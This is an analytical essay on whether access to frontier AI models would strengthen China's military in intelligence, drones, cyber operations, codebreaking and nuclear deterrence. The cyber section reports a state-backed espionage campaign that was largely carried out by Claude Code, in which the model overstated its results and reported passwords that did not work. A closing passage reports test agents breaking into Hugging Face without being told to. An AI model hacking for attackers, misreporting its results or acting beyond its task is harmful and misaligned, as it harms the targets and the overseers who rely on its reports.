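Recorded Future, a security company, nevertheless thinks it likely that the PLA has bought generative AI for intelligence work and uses DeepSeek for some of it. Its main evidence for the use of DeepSeek is a defence contractor's claim to have supplied the PLA with a DeepSeek-based model for analysing public sources. A state-owned defence institute proposed a broader model in a December 2024 patent application. It would be trained on every main kind of intelligence, from intercepted signals to human agents' reports, so that it could help at each stage of intelligence work.

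Some researchers at the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences, including the team behind ChatBIT, wrote in 2024 that current models invented facts too often to be used directly in analysing public sources. Colleagues warned that the limits of a ChatGPT-like system could be catastrophic in a command system. They also complained that suitable training text was scarce, partly because it is difficult to train a model on state secrets.

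Current models already translate and summarise well enough to save analysts time, and better ones would produce fewer invented facts. They would help less with secrecy or political bias. Recorded Future notes that models built to conform to Communist Party ideology could make Chinese intelligence less objective. A more capable model with the same bias might just make wrong conclusions more persuasive.

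### Drones and targeting

A drone that relies on a distant data centre loses its guidance when the enemy jams the radio link. Even with a good link, a drone flying at 30 metres a second covers 60 metres while it waits two seconds for an answer. The software therefore has to run on board, where weight and battery power limit the computer. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion weights, which would take up 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte each, while a small drone's computer has a few tens of gigabytes at most. A model with 1.5 billion weights would fit easily, so military researchers work on shrinking models by distillation.

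Some Chinese writing on this subject is confused. The Jamestown Foundation reports that PLA experts consider R1 too large for small unmanned platforms and describes the V3 model as a more compact alternative. But V3 has the same number of weights as R1. Another Chinese article says that DeepSeek can run on drones because it is about an eighth the size of GPT-4, but OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size. A more believable complaint is that V3 sometimes gives unstable tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively.

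A famous model's name on a weapon can also mislead. In February 2025 NORINCO unveiled the P60, a vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour on combat-support tasks and that BusinessWorld described as "powered by DeepSeek". At that speed the vehicle covers 14 metres every second, so a large language model that takes seconds to answer is unlikely to be steering it. The model might interpret orders or plan a route while narrower software drives.

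Most of the targeting requests that Probasco and colleagues found were about locating, identifying and tracking targets, and a few were about assessing the damage afterwards. Units wanted to spot camouflaged soldiers and to make missiles better at telling a target from its background. Specialised vision software does much of this work, so a new frontier model that writes better code or essays adds little directly.

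Data is harder to get than software. Anyone can collect photographs of an American destroyer in port, but a missile needs to recognise the same ship in infrared, at night, from above and next to decoys. The PLA lacks much of the data needed for this, according to Georgetown researchers whose article The Decoder summarised.

The PLA may be trying to simulate signature data it cannot collect. McFaul and Bresnick report that in May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which are subject to US export controls, to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with "DeepSeek-70B" and Qwen-32B. If this work produced realistic signatures of American equipment, it would supply some of the missing data, and stronger models might supply more. But the accuracy of a simulated signature depends on its assumptions, and the PLA would need some real signatures to check it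 against. "DeepSeek-70B" is probably the version of R1 that DeepSeek built on Meta's Llama, in which case the laboratory planned to use American weights as well as American chips.

For drones, good sensor data and the ability to build and replace large numbers of machines matter much more than the quality of the best available chatbot. China's strengths in robotics, batteries and manufacturing probably help its drone forces more than access to a frontier model would.

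### Cyber operations

A model's skill has its most direct effect in cyber operations, as even supporters of the absorption view tend to accept. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented case. In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, which it later attributed with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial firms, chemical manufacturers and government bodies. Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025). Few of the intrusions succeeded, and Anthropic found that Claude sometimes overstated its results or reported stolen passwords that did not work.

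The case is strong evidence of how fast a state can absorb AI for this purpose, although Anthropic did not say that the hackers belonged to the PLA, and China also has civilian intelligence services. Claude Code became generally available only in May 2025, so the group needed about four months to build a campaign around it. That is close to the speed that supporters of denial expect, and the PLA's public record shows no adoption of drones or command systems nearly that fast.

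There is less evidence about the PLA itself. The House committees found a notice, dated 10 July, for a cyber range, a practice network for rehearsing operations. DeepSeek was to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on it. McFaul and Bresnick describe a March 2025 notice from Anhui Province with the same two phrases, so the two notices may belong to one project. According to IANS, the committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese military had used DeepSeek. They did report that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence unit had made several visits to the headquarters of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. From this the committees inferred, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not say what the visitors discussed.

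#### How good the models have become

The models the hackers used in 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, an account of tests on its hardest simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and left no deliberate way in. Both OpenAI models did original security research to get through, and they compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

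The conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models more initial access than the designers had intended. A real company might notice an intruder and shut it out. The espionage campaign against real organisations mostly failed, although it used weaker models.

Tests by the security company Irregular also show a large jump between the two generations. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which includes attempts to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware, success on easy challenges rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra. On hard challenges it rose from 17 to 39 percent. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult category, "elite".

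#### How far behind the open models are

Nobody can stop the Chinese military from using an open-weight model, even if OpenAI refuses to serve it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's finding that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in cyber skills, down from six to ten months in 2025. Two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are among those that have narrowed the gap.

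A lag of a few months matters when skills improve this fast. AISI measures how long a human expert would need for the tasks that models complete with 80 percent reliability. In February 2026 it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, and later models exceeded that trend, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind the leader can handle tasks about a third to a little over half as long. AISI cautions that its comparison does not predict whether open models will repeat the jumps made by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which came after the period it covers.

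Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that Chinese labs can at least make large advances of their own. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training. This lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, but the previous Kimi model had scored only 33 percent. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, so the PLA can run the model on its own machines, and its hackers could probably restore some of what Moonshot removed.

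CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese models by what they can do as well as by how far they trail, and finds that they can already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations. Capability is the right measure for older or poorly defended networks, where a model may be good enough without being the best. Against a well-defended target, the newest model can succeed where earlier ones fail, as GPT-5.6 Sol and its successors did on AISI's network.

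China already has much of what it needs to use such models. Probasco and colleagues cite the Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon campaigns as signs that China can monitor American telecommunications and might be able to disrupt critical infrastructure. Its hackers know how to choose targets and stay hidden. A better model would let them attack more networks with the same number of people.

Breaking into a network is only part of a military operation. To delay an American fleet, the PLA would have to enter the right logistics network, remain there unnoticed until a war began, and then do damage that took longer to repair than the fleet could wait. Defenders can also use frontier models to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them. So an advantage in hacking skill could lead to many more intrusions without deciding the outcome of a campaign.

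### Codebreaking

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models, and informed the US government before telling the public. They did not name the algorithms or disclose their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

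The statement identified no immediate threat to the public, and Britain's cybersecurity agency agreed. The agency also confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects American secrets and intercepts foreign ones, had urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to move faster to the new standards.

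A weakness of this kind can be more useful to a military than a better chatbot, because one discovery may apply to every message that uses the algorithm. It is also easy to steal, far easier than a model's weights, because the method may fit into a few pages of mathematics. A state that obtained it would still need the encrypted messages, enough computing power to apply the method, and people to read the results, all of which large intelligence services have.

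China might not need to steal anything. If two American companies found weaknesses independently, the discoveries probably owed more to the models' capabilities than to luck, and a Chinese laboratory with a similar model might find them too. If Chinese models were as far behind in mathematics as open models are in hacking, a rough guess is that this could happen between April and July 2027, about when the two companies plan to finish switching. The real gap may be longer because the American models were unreleased, but knowing that a weakness exists also gives others a reason to look for it.

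Switching encryption standards protects future messages but not those a rival has already recorded. Probasco and colleagues found a PLA request for AI to test the strength of several encryption techniques, one of which was probably MISTY1, a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Units checking their own security would have little use for an old Japanese cipher, and Probasco and colleagues take the request as a sign that the PLA may want to read historical collections as well as current messages.

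### American adoption

The United States has better access to frontier models than anyone else, so its experience is a good test of what access alone achieves. In July 2025 the Pentagon announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. At its ceiling, each contract would be worth more than a third of the combined value of all the priced PLA awards that McFaul and colleagues counted over two years, although their count leaves out secret work.

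American forces have also used AI in combat. Their best-known system, the Maven Smart System made by the software company Palantir, helps staffs plan and find targets. The Decoder reports that American decision-support projects tend to concentrate on planning and managing forces, while the PLA also wants to track foreign opinion and manipulate its adversaries' perceptions. The evidence suggests an American lead in absorption, since the American record consists largely of systems in use, while China's consists largely of requests. Some of that difference may exist only because the PLA has not fought a war in decades.

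In early 2026 the Pentagon nearly lost Anthropic, one of its main suppliers, in a dispute over the company's refusal to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Washington responded by classifying Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, which The Decoder said in March effectively cut it off from government work. The Georgetown researchers thought this weakened the United States because national security required closer partnerships with such companies.

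Anthropic and the government still had some contact in December, when Anthropic told the government about the cryptographic weaknesses. The NSA also asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research, according to The New York Times. This contact does not mean that the armed forces are using Claude again.

The dispute shows that a military may not be able to use the best model built in its own country. Models from other American companies could replace Claude, but engineers would have to adapt and retest the tools they had built around it. A PLA unit with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek does not risk losing access in this way, and Chinese companies would find it much harder to refuse their government. But the PLA gets weaker models and less help from the people who built them.

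Neither side buys technology especially well. The Georgetown researchers describe American procurement as moving at a "glacial pace", and want AI companies to send engineers and data scientists to work alongside the military rather than just sell it licences. The PLA sets short deadlines, but many of its notices also require bidders to be at least three years old, which excludes the newest firms. Probasco and colleagues contrast this with the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which exists to work with start-ups. The PLA makes exceptions for products it wants badly enough, and was asking for DeepSeek's models when the company was less than three years old.

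### Where access matters more than absorption

Access to a better model matters most where users can check the result immediately and act on it without a large organisation. Hacking and codebreaking both qualify, since an intrusion either works or fails and a decrypted message is readable. China already has the hackers, the intelligence services and probably the recorded encrypted traffic. The denial view is largely right in these fields, and a model six months newer could break into networks that its predecessor could not.

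Translation and the analysis of public documents also require little reorganisation, but older models are good enough for much of the work, and the PLA can download them free from Chinese companies. Denying it the newest American model would make this work only slightly slower and less accurate.

Absorption matters more in drone warfare and in the command of large forces, where the PLA lacks combat data and has officers whose judgment its leaders doubt. If the denial view were right here too, new PLA drones should start to improve soon after each major model release. Public tenders and patents show no such pattern so far, but they contain so little about performance that one could easily exist without appearing in them.

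## Whether an AI lead could threaten nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons let a weak country refuse a much stronger one. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic power but little ability to make its government do things it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, gave this example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. An AI lead would remove this limit on a stronger country's power if it let that country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could fire, but not if it only improved the country's hacking or drones.

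### What a disarming strike must achieve

One detailed argument that AI could make such a strike possible comes from Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the danger could arrive by the mid-2030s. In his account, the attacker must do all of these things almost at once:

1. Stop the target from launching on warning, which means firing its missiles after it detects an attack but before the first warhead lands.
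2. Find and sink missile submarines at sea.
3. Find and destroy missile launchers that move by road.
4. Destroy missile silos, whose positions are known but which can survive anything short of a very close hit.
5. Shoot down whatever the target still manages to fire.

A counterforce strike also faces a political obstacle. Cold War planners expected fallout from one to kill tens of millions of people, and leaders recoiled from that. Pimpale thinks better guidance could weaken this restraint. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, estimates that a missile landing within 10 to 15 metres of a silo could destroy it with a 0.3-kiloton warhead, whereas Cold War warheads often had yields of hundreds of kilotons. With such small warheads, deaths might number in the tens of thousands.

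### How much the attacker would have to destroy

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*. The American military stockpile is about 3,700 and the Russian one about 4,400, as El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reported. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, give a breakdown of the Chinese force. Grouped by how China bases the weapons, the figures in their table, *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026*, are:

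| Force | Launchers | Warheads |
|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles in silos | 343 | 221 |
| Intercontinental missiles on trucks | 132 | 188 |
| Missiles on six submarines | 72 | 72 |
| Intermediate-range missiles on trucks | 300 | 100 |
| Bombers | 20 | 20 |
| Warheads for launchers not yet in service | – | 19 |

China has more silos than warheads to put in them. An attacker who could not tell the loaded silos from the empty ones would have to hit them all. At two warheads per silo, that would use nearly 700 of the roughly 1,800 warheads the United States keeps deployed. AI might help identify the loaded silos, but it would not weaken the concrete that protects them.

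China's submarines add less protection than their number suggests. The Federation of American Scientists judged in *Chinese Nuclear Weapons, 2025* that missiles launched from the waters where the submarines operate could not reach the continental United States. If that still holds, China's ability to retaliate against American cities rests mainly on its missiles in silos and on trucks, although the submarines could still hit American bases and allies in Asia.

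Even a very good attack on the trucks would probably miss some. If an attacker had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of the 132 intercontinental launchers, and each attempt was independent, about seven would survive on average. The chance of destroying all of them would be about 0.1 percent. At 99 percent per launcher, that chance would rise to only 27 percent. In practice, failures would tend to happen together, because a single trick that fooled the attacker's software could hide dozens of trucks.

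A surprise attack would be much easier in peacetime, when the two governments have the least reason to fight. Kristensen and Korda think China may have 34 or fewer warheads deployed with its forces and keeps the rest in storage. The trucks spend most of their time in garrisons at known locations. In a crisis, China would send them out and fit more warheads to its missiles.

### Beating the warning system

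A land-based missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and China. During that time, satellites have to detect the launch, radars confirm it, leaders decide what to do, and crews receive the order and fire. If an attacker delayed any of these steps long enough, the defender's missiles would still be in their silos when the warheads arrived.

Submarines close to the coast could cut missile flight time to about ten minutes by firing on a flattened path. Pimpale cites an estimate by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press that Russian leaders would need at least 15 minutes to understand an attack and respond. He considers this part of the strike the least dependent on AI, since the missiles already exist.

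AI would help most with hacking the warning and communication systems. But the attacker could not safely rehearse on the real networks, and the target might go on alert if it discovered an intrusion. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also stress how many backups there are. The American nuclear command system has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with orders to follow if the country has been destroyed. A successful hack would more likely delay retaliation by some minutes than prevent it.

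China is building its own early-warning system, but it can launch on warning only the missiles that have warheads on them. In peacetime that may be a small fraction of its force.

### Finding submarines

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies listen for submarines. The sea is noisy and getting noisier as shipping increases, while submarines are getting quieter. Nuclear submarines are so hard to hear that they have sometimes collided with one another.

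AI could search for faint traces in several kinds of data at once: sound, disturbances in the Earth's magnetic field, satellite images and intercepted signals. This is called data fusion, and it suits machine learning because a pattern too weak to notice in one source may show up when software combines several. But each source has a physical limit that better software cannot remove:

- Satellite radar works at night and through cloud. It can't see the submarine, only the slight wake it leaves on the surface, which fades if the submarine goes deeper or slower.
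- Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light, can detect even a stationary submarine to a depth of about 200 metres. Cloud and sea ice block it, and China often has cloud over the waters where it keeps its submarines.
- Magnetic sensors detect the steel hull, but the signal falls with the cube of distance. Pimpale mentions a Chinese device with a range of about six kilometres. To work at 60 kilometres, it would have to be a thousand times more sensitive.
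- Powerful sonar can pick up echoes from a silent submarine at perhaps 50 to 100 kilometres, but it gives away the position of the searching ship.

Underwater drones could follow a submarine once another sensor had found it. AI would help them navigate and decide what to do without a human controller. It would do less to extend their battery life, and diesel engines, the alternative, are loud. The submarine could also lead a pursuing drone past warships from its own side, a tactic Soviet crews called "delousing".

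The attacker needs to know where each submarine is at the moment of the strike. Pimpale says a one-megaton nuclear depth charge can destroy a modern submarine within about 2.25 miles. A submarine that slipped away from its pursuer at five miles an hour could be anywhere within five miles after an hour. Covering that circle would take at least five such weapons by area alone, and covering the larger circle after ten hours would take nearly 500.

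Submarines have been temporarily vulnerable before. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for much of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s because they were noisy and many had to pass American microphones on the seabed between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the Atlantic. Pimpale thinks something similar could happen again because a country with a large AI lead might build a surveillance network in two to four years, while its rival would need five to seven to bring new submarines into service.

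Tom Stefanick comes to the opposite conclusion in a 2025 study. According to Winter-Levy, Stefanick examines how each side could respond to the other's moves and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right if both sides develop technology at a similar pace. Pimpale and Stefanick disagree mostly about how much faster one side could move than the other.

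The US Navy, which probably knows more than anyone about finding submarines, is still preparing to replace its missile submarines with a new class. This suggests it does not expect them to become easy to find soon.

### Finding trucks

Mobile launchers are an easier target because they are large vehicles on roads, and commercial radar satellites can already image moving objects of that size. A satellite now passes over a given area about every half hour, which leaves a launcher time to drive from one shelter to the next. Enough satellites would close that gap. The United States plans to launch the first of a new set of tracking satellites in 2028, and Pimpale thinks the country could build such a network without any AI lead.

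AI would mainly help by reading the images, and developers could train it on the many pictures of the launchers from China's military parades. Even a rough location is useful because the attacker could bombard the surrounding area, and a smaller area needs fewer warheads.

China has cheap countermeasures. It could cover stretches of road with metal mesh to block radar and cloth to block cameras. It could also send out decoy trucks or jam the satellites. Pimpale estimates that this would take weeks or months. The attacker might respond with satellites that detect exhaust fumes leaking from the covered roads, and China might then switch to electric trucks or seal the tunnels.

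Pimpale argues that even if the target's launchers survive, it is worse off because it has turned a cheap mobile force into an expensive one tied to a few protected roads. This is a real loss, but it falls far short of disarmament.

### Shooting down the rest

After a US first strike, missile defence would only have to stop China's surviving missiles, which could be a handful.

A small missile defence could matter greatly after a successful first strike, though decoys could undo most of its value. The United States has 44 interceptors designed to defend the whole country against long-range missiles, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target. If only seven single-warhead missiles survived a first strike, the United States could fire six interceptors at each and would have about a 94 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming the shots were independent. If each missile also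 released three decoys that looked exactly like the warhead, the same 44 interceptors would have to cover 28 objects, and about two real warheads would get through on average.

AI might help tell warheads from decoys, but it would be hard to train because a rival can hide its decoys or behave misleadingly in tests. Parnas saw the same difficulty in Reagan's missile shield.

#### The cost-exchange example

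If the defender can add interceptors more cheaply than its rival can add missiles, it can eventually overcome decoys and bad aim by buying more interceptors. The cost-exchange ratio measures this relative cost as the amount one side must spend to neutralise each dollar the other side spends on a weapon.

In Pimpale's example, the country that fears a first strike can build another missile for $1 million, and its rival needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it. Missile defence loses because it costs ten times as much as the missiles it stops. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile still cost $1 million, defence would cost a tenth as much as the missiles and would win.

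That is a hundredfold fall in price, but Pimpale forecasts only that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. A tenfold fall would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the defence would match the attacker's spending only if every shot hit. With a 55 percent chance of a hit per shot, the defence needs four interceptors for a 96 percent chance of stopping one warhead, so it would still spend four dollars for every dollar spent on the missile. Better software might improve the aim, but Pimpale's example is more favourable to the defence than his forecast supports.

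In his longer essay, he expects the price of an American ground-based interceptor to fall more than twentyfold, from about $70 million to $3 million. But he also thinks a company such as SpaceX could already build one for about a quarter of the present price without help from AI, so AI would account for a roughly sixfold reduction. Each interceptor also sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and AI would do little to reduce the price of digging and concrete. With the silo included, the total falls less than fourfold, from $91 million to $24 million. Housing several interceptors together would make the reduction larger.

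Interceptors in orbit would hit missiles soon after launch, before they could release decoys. Pimpale proposes 100,000 of them and estimates the cost at $20 billion, half to build them and half to launch them. So many are needed because each interceptor circles the Earth and is usually out of range of any given launch site. He estimates it would take 10,000 to be sure of stopping one missile from a given spot, and 100,000 to stop ten fired from the same spot in quick succession.

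On these figures, stopping each extra missile in such a salvo would cost another $2 billion. One Chinese submarine carries 12 missiles, more than the proposed network could handle. Missiles fired from widely separated places would be easier to stop, so the country firing them has good reason to launch them from close together.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an essay on AI and deterrence, gives a smaller requirement of more than 1,600 interceptors for one North Korean missile, and many times that for a modern missile that climbs faster. Winter-Levy cites talk of spending $3.5 trillion over 20 years on an American system that might stop North Korea's arsenal but not Russia's. Pimpale's $20 billion estimate is for a different plan and excludes the cost of running and replacing the network. Still, the $3.5 trillion figure is more than 100 times larger, which makes it hard to put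 much weight on the lower estimate.

### When both countries have the technology

The example also assumes that AI makes only one country's weapons cheaper. If it cuts both countries' costs tenfold, the missile costs $100,000 and the interceptor $1 million, and the defence is back to spending ten dollars for every dollar of missile. In general:

new ratio = old ratio × (fall in missile cost ÷ fall in interceptor cost)

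If the leader cut the cost of its interceptors by the full hundredfold and its rival's missiles became ten times cheaper, the cost ratio would be 10 × (10 ÷ 100), or one to one. The rival could therefore restore much of its position with a less capable model.

A copied, published or stolen American model that helped Chinese engineers design cheaper missiles and better decoys would offset part of an American lead. The effect would depend on China's ability to turn those designs into weapons. China has the factories and engineers to do so, and it also has its own AI companies, so it might get most of this benefit without American models. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes for that reason that an American lead would probably not disarm China. Russia, which has almost no AI industry, would depend far more on models from abroad.

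Whether the United States could disarm China depends as much on time as on cost. Pimpale estimates that the United States leads China in AI by about seven months, and that a country would need two to five years to turn a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm its rival. If the lead stayed at seven months, China would match the models the United States started with well before the Americans finished building, and could use its own models to design countermeasures. The danger therefore depends on the lead growing to several years, which Pimpale thinks could happen because AI that speeds up AI research would help the leader most.

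Leaked or borrowed AI capabilities could also make China better able to attack American nuclear forces. But China has about 620 warheads, too few to attack American silos and also bombard large areas of ocean to destroy submarines, so for now more warheads would help it more than better AI models.

### Why deterrence may survive

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think nuclear deterrence will probably outlast even large advances in AI. Much of their case rests on the countermeasures already described, which often require no advanced technology. The targeted country can use netting, decoys and faster trucks to make its weapons harder to find, while the attacker has to find almost all of them at the same moment.

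They also point out that nobody can test a disarming strike. An air force can practise bombing, and a hacker can practise on a copy of a network, but no country can rehearse against all of another's submarines, trucks and silos at once. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president would have to believe that the system had identified every decoy, and risk American cities on that belief. This objection seems stronger than any argument about a particular sensor, because even if a more capable model gave a more convincing answer, the president would have no better way to check it.

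Even with a perfect missile shield, a country could still face nuclear retaliation, because its target could smuggle a weapon into a port or send one in an underwater drone. A country that faced no threat of nuclear retaliation might also choose not to attack. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it alone had nuclear weapons.

Their argument is weaker if a government would accept some retaliation. American policy has long included damage limitation, the aim of destroying enough of a rival's weapons to reduce the harm the rival could do. Its supporters see a great difference between losing two cities and losing twenty. Many academics reply that no sane leader would choose either. If the supporters are right about how leaders think, AI could change what a government is willing to risk without finding every launcher. This is more plausible against China than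 against Russia because China's force is smaller. If a tenth of the warheads on China's truck-mounted long-range missiles survived, China would have about 19 to fire.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani also say that very rapid progress in AI could change their conclusion. The worst case may be an improvement that outsiders cannot see. Other countries would notice thousands of new interceptors in orbit and have years to respond, but they might not notice that a new model had learned to find their launchers in images the attacker was already collecting. Once the satellite network exists, such a sudden change is easier to imagine for truck-mounted launchers than for submarines, because the attacker does not yet have the sensors to find submarines.

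### What belief alone could do

A government that merely fears losing its ability to retaliate can build more missiles, put more warheads on alert or try to slow its rival's AI projects, as supporters of MAIM suggest. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects such governments to take more risks with AI in their nuclear systems, including by automating warning and launch.

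China's arsenal has more than doubled since 2019, but AI is unlikely to have been the original reason, because the growth began before frontier models attracted much military attention. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, argues that since the 1960s the size and shape of the force have followed Chinese leaders' judgement of who their main adversary is, and that a force built against the Soviet Union is not enough against the United States. AI may give Beijing another reason to continue the buildup.

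China's recent warhead numbers don't suggest panic. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, but China added only about 20 in 2025 and would have to build them several times faster to reach that number. It also keeps only a small fraction of its warheads with its missiles, and would probably keep more there if it feared a surprise attack in the near future. Beijing may still worry about the 2030s, and its new silos give it room to expand quickly.

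### What would settle the question

Contracts for Golden Dome, the American missile defence project, should eventually show what an interceptor costs. The cost of stopping one warhead would be that of an interceptor, including its silo or its launch into orbit, multiplied by the number of shots needed. Pimpale's argument would be much stronger if that total fell below the cost of an additional Chinese missile with its decoys, but not if Chinese missile costs fell just as fast.

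Tests of missile defenses would be informative if the interceptors faced many missiles at once, with decoys that the interceptors' designers had never seen. Public evidence on whether submarines can be tracked will probably be mostly indirect, because navies keep their tracking records secret. A navy could test this by trying to follow all of its own submarines for several weeks, and outsiders might infer the result from what it bought afterwards. If the United States cut back on missile submarines and spent the money on other nuclear forces, that would be a strong sign that the submarines had become easy to find.

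The best evidence on the truck-mounted launchers would come after the new radar satellites start operating. If China covers its patrol roads, adds decoys and keeps more launchers away from their garrisons, that would show it takes the threat seriously. American analysts could then check how often their software loses a launcher whose location they know from other intelligence. A loss rate of even a few percent would leave several missiles for the defences to stop.

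## Whether AI makes a crisis harder to control

A government whose missiles are safe can still start a nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, its leaders have to work out what the other side is doing, often within minutes and from poor information. AI could make that harder if it leaves them less time, if they trust it too much, or if it raises false alarms or causes accidents that look like attacks.

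### Less time to decide

Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning of nuclear attack and choose a response, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026). Weapons such as Russia's Avangard and China's DF-27 could cut that to less than ten minutes. After a rocket launches them, they glide and steer towards the target instead of following a predictable arc. They are not much faster than ordinary long-range missiles, but they can fly around radars, so the defender detects them later. AI-based guidance helps them change course at thousands of miles an hour.

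AI is only partly responsible for this. Russia put its Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle into service in 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. Satellites can still detect the rocket's heat at launch, so the defender mostly loses time to learn where the weapon is going.

Conventional war may put more pressure on leaders. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz expects armed forces to use AI to find and strike targets faster than an enemy can react. A government that thinks it could lose a war in days, or lose its leaders in the opening hours, may plan to launch on warning or give commanders advance permission to fire. Both steps save time by removing chances to notice a mistake. Hurried leaders also tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. According to AI Frontiers, many of the most dangerous American options came up in the first days of the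 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, and the government had time to drop them.

AI can also give leaders more time to decide, a general argument that Horowitz makes. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive, the warning crew needs eight to confirm the launch, and passing on an order and firing takes ten. The leader has 12 minutes to think. Software that confirmed the launch in three minutes would give him 17, but the extra five minutes help only if the faster answer is right.

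### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgment when that judgment is better. Horowitz cites experiments by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in which people did a monitoring task with or without a very reliable but imperfect automated aid. The people with the aid did worse. They missed events that it failed to flag, and they followed its advice when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

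The same thing happened in war in 2003, when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft after their crews relied on a system that had misidentified the planes. Horowitz also mentions the Air France crash of 2009, but that example fits poorly because the autopilot had switched itself off when the speed sensors iced over, and the pilots then mishandled the aircraft.

Leaders can fall into automation bias even when they make every decision themselves. Kimball (2026) warns in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that software may give commanders a menu of responses that leaves out more creative ones. A general who picks one of three options may never learn that the software left out a fourth.

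### False alarms

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system, Oko, reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would not have begun with only five missiles, a judgment he based on his understanding of how nuclear wars were expected to start rather than on anything on his screen.

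Oko did not use machine learning. Horowitz raises the case because a military that trusted AI with early warning might reduce or eliminate its watch officers, and a future officer in Petrov's position might believe a false alarm. Developers would also have to train the software on simulated nuclear attacks, because no data set of real ones exists, and an enemy or a third party could try to hack or fool it.

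Most alarms from even very good warning software would be false, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in a million. The software detects every attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. There would be about 100 false alarms for every real one. An officer could serve a whole career without seeing a false alarm, and so would have good reason to trust the first one. Even if engineers made false alarms ten times rarer, ten out of eleven alarms would still be false.

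If a crisis raises the chance of an attack on a given day to one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system is about 91 percent likely to be real. Commanders would be right to take it seriously, so a false alarm on that day could be catastrophic.

### An accident that looks like an attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had told them to attack it.

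If American AI agents got into a Chinese military network in the same way, Beijing would see a break-in from American computers. Washington could say that nobody had ordered it, but it would say the same after a deliberate attack. Horowitz notes that it is hard to show that software caused something by accident. Computer logs are easier to fake than the broken rudder that investigators might examine after a collision at sea, and handing them over could reveal how a secret system works.

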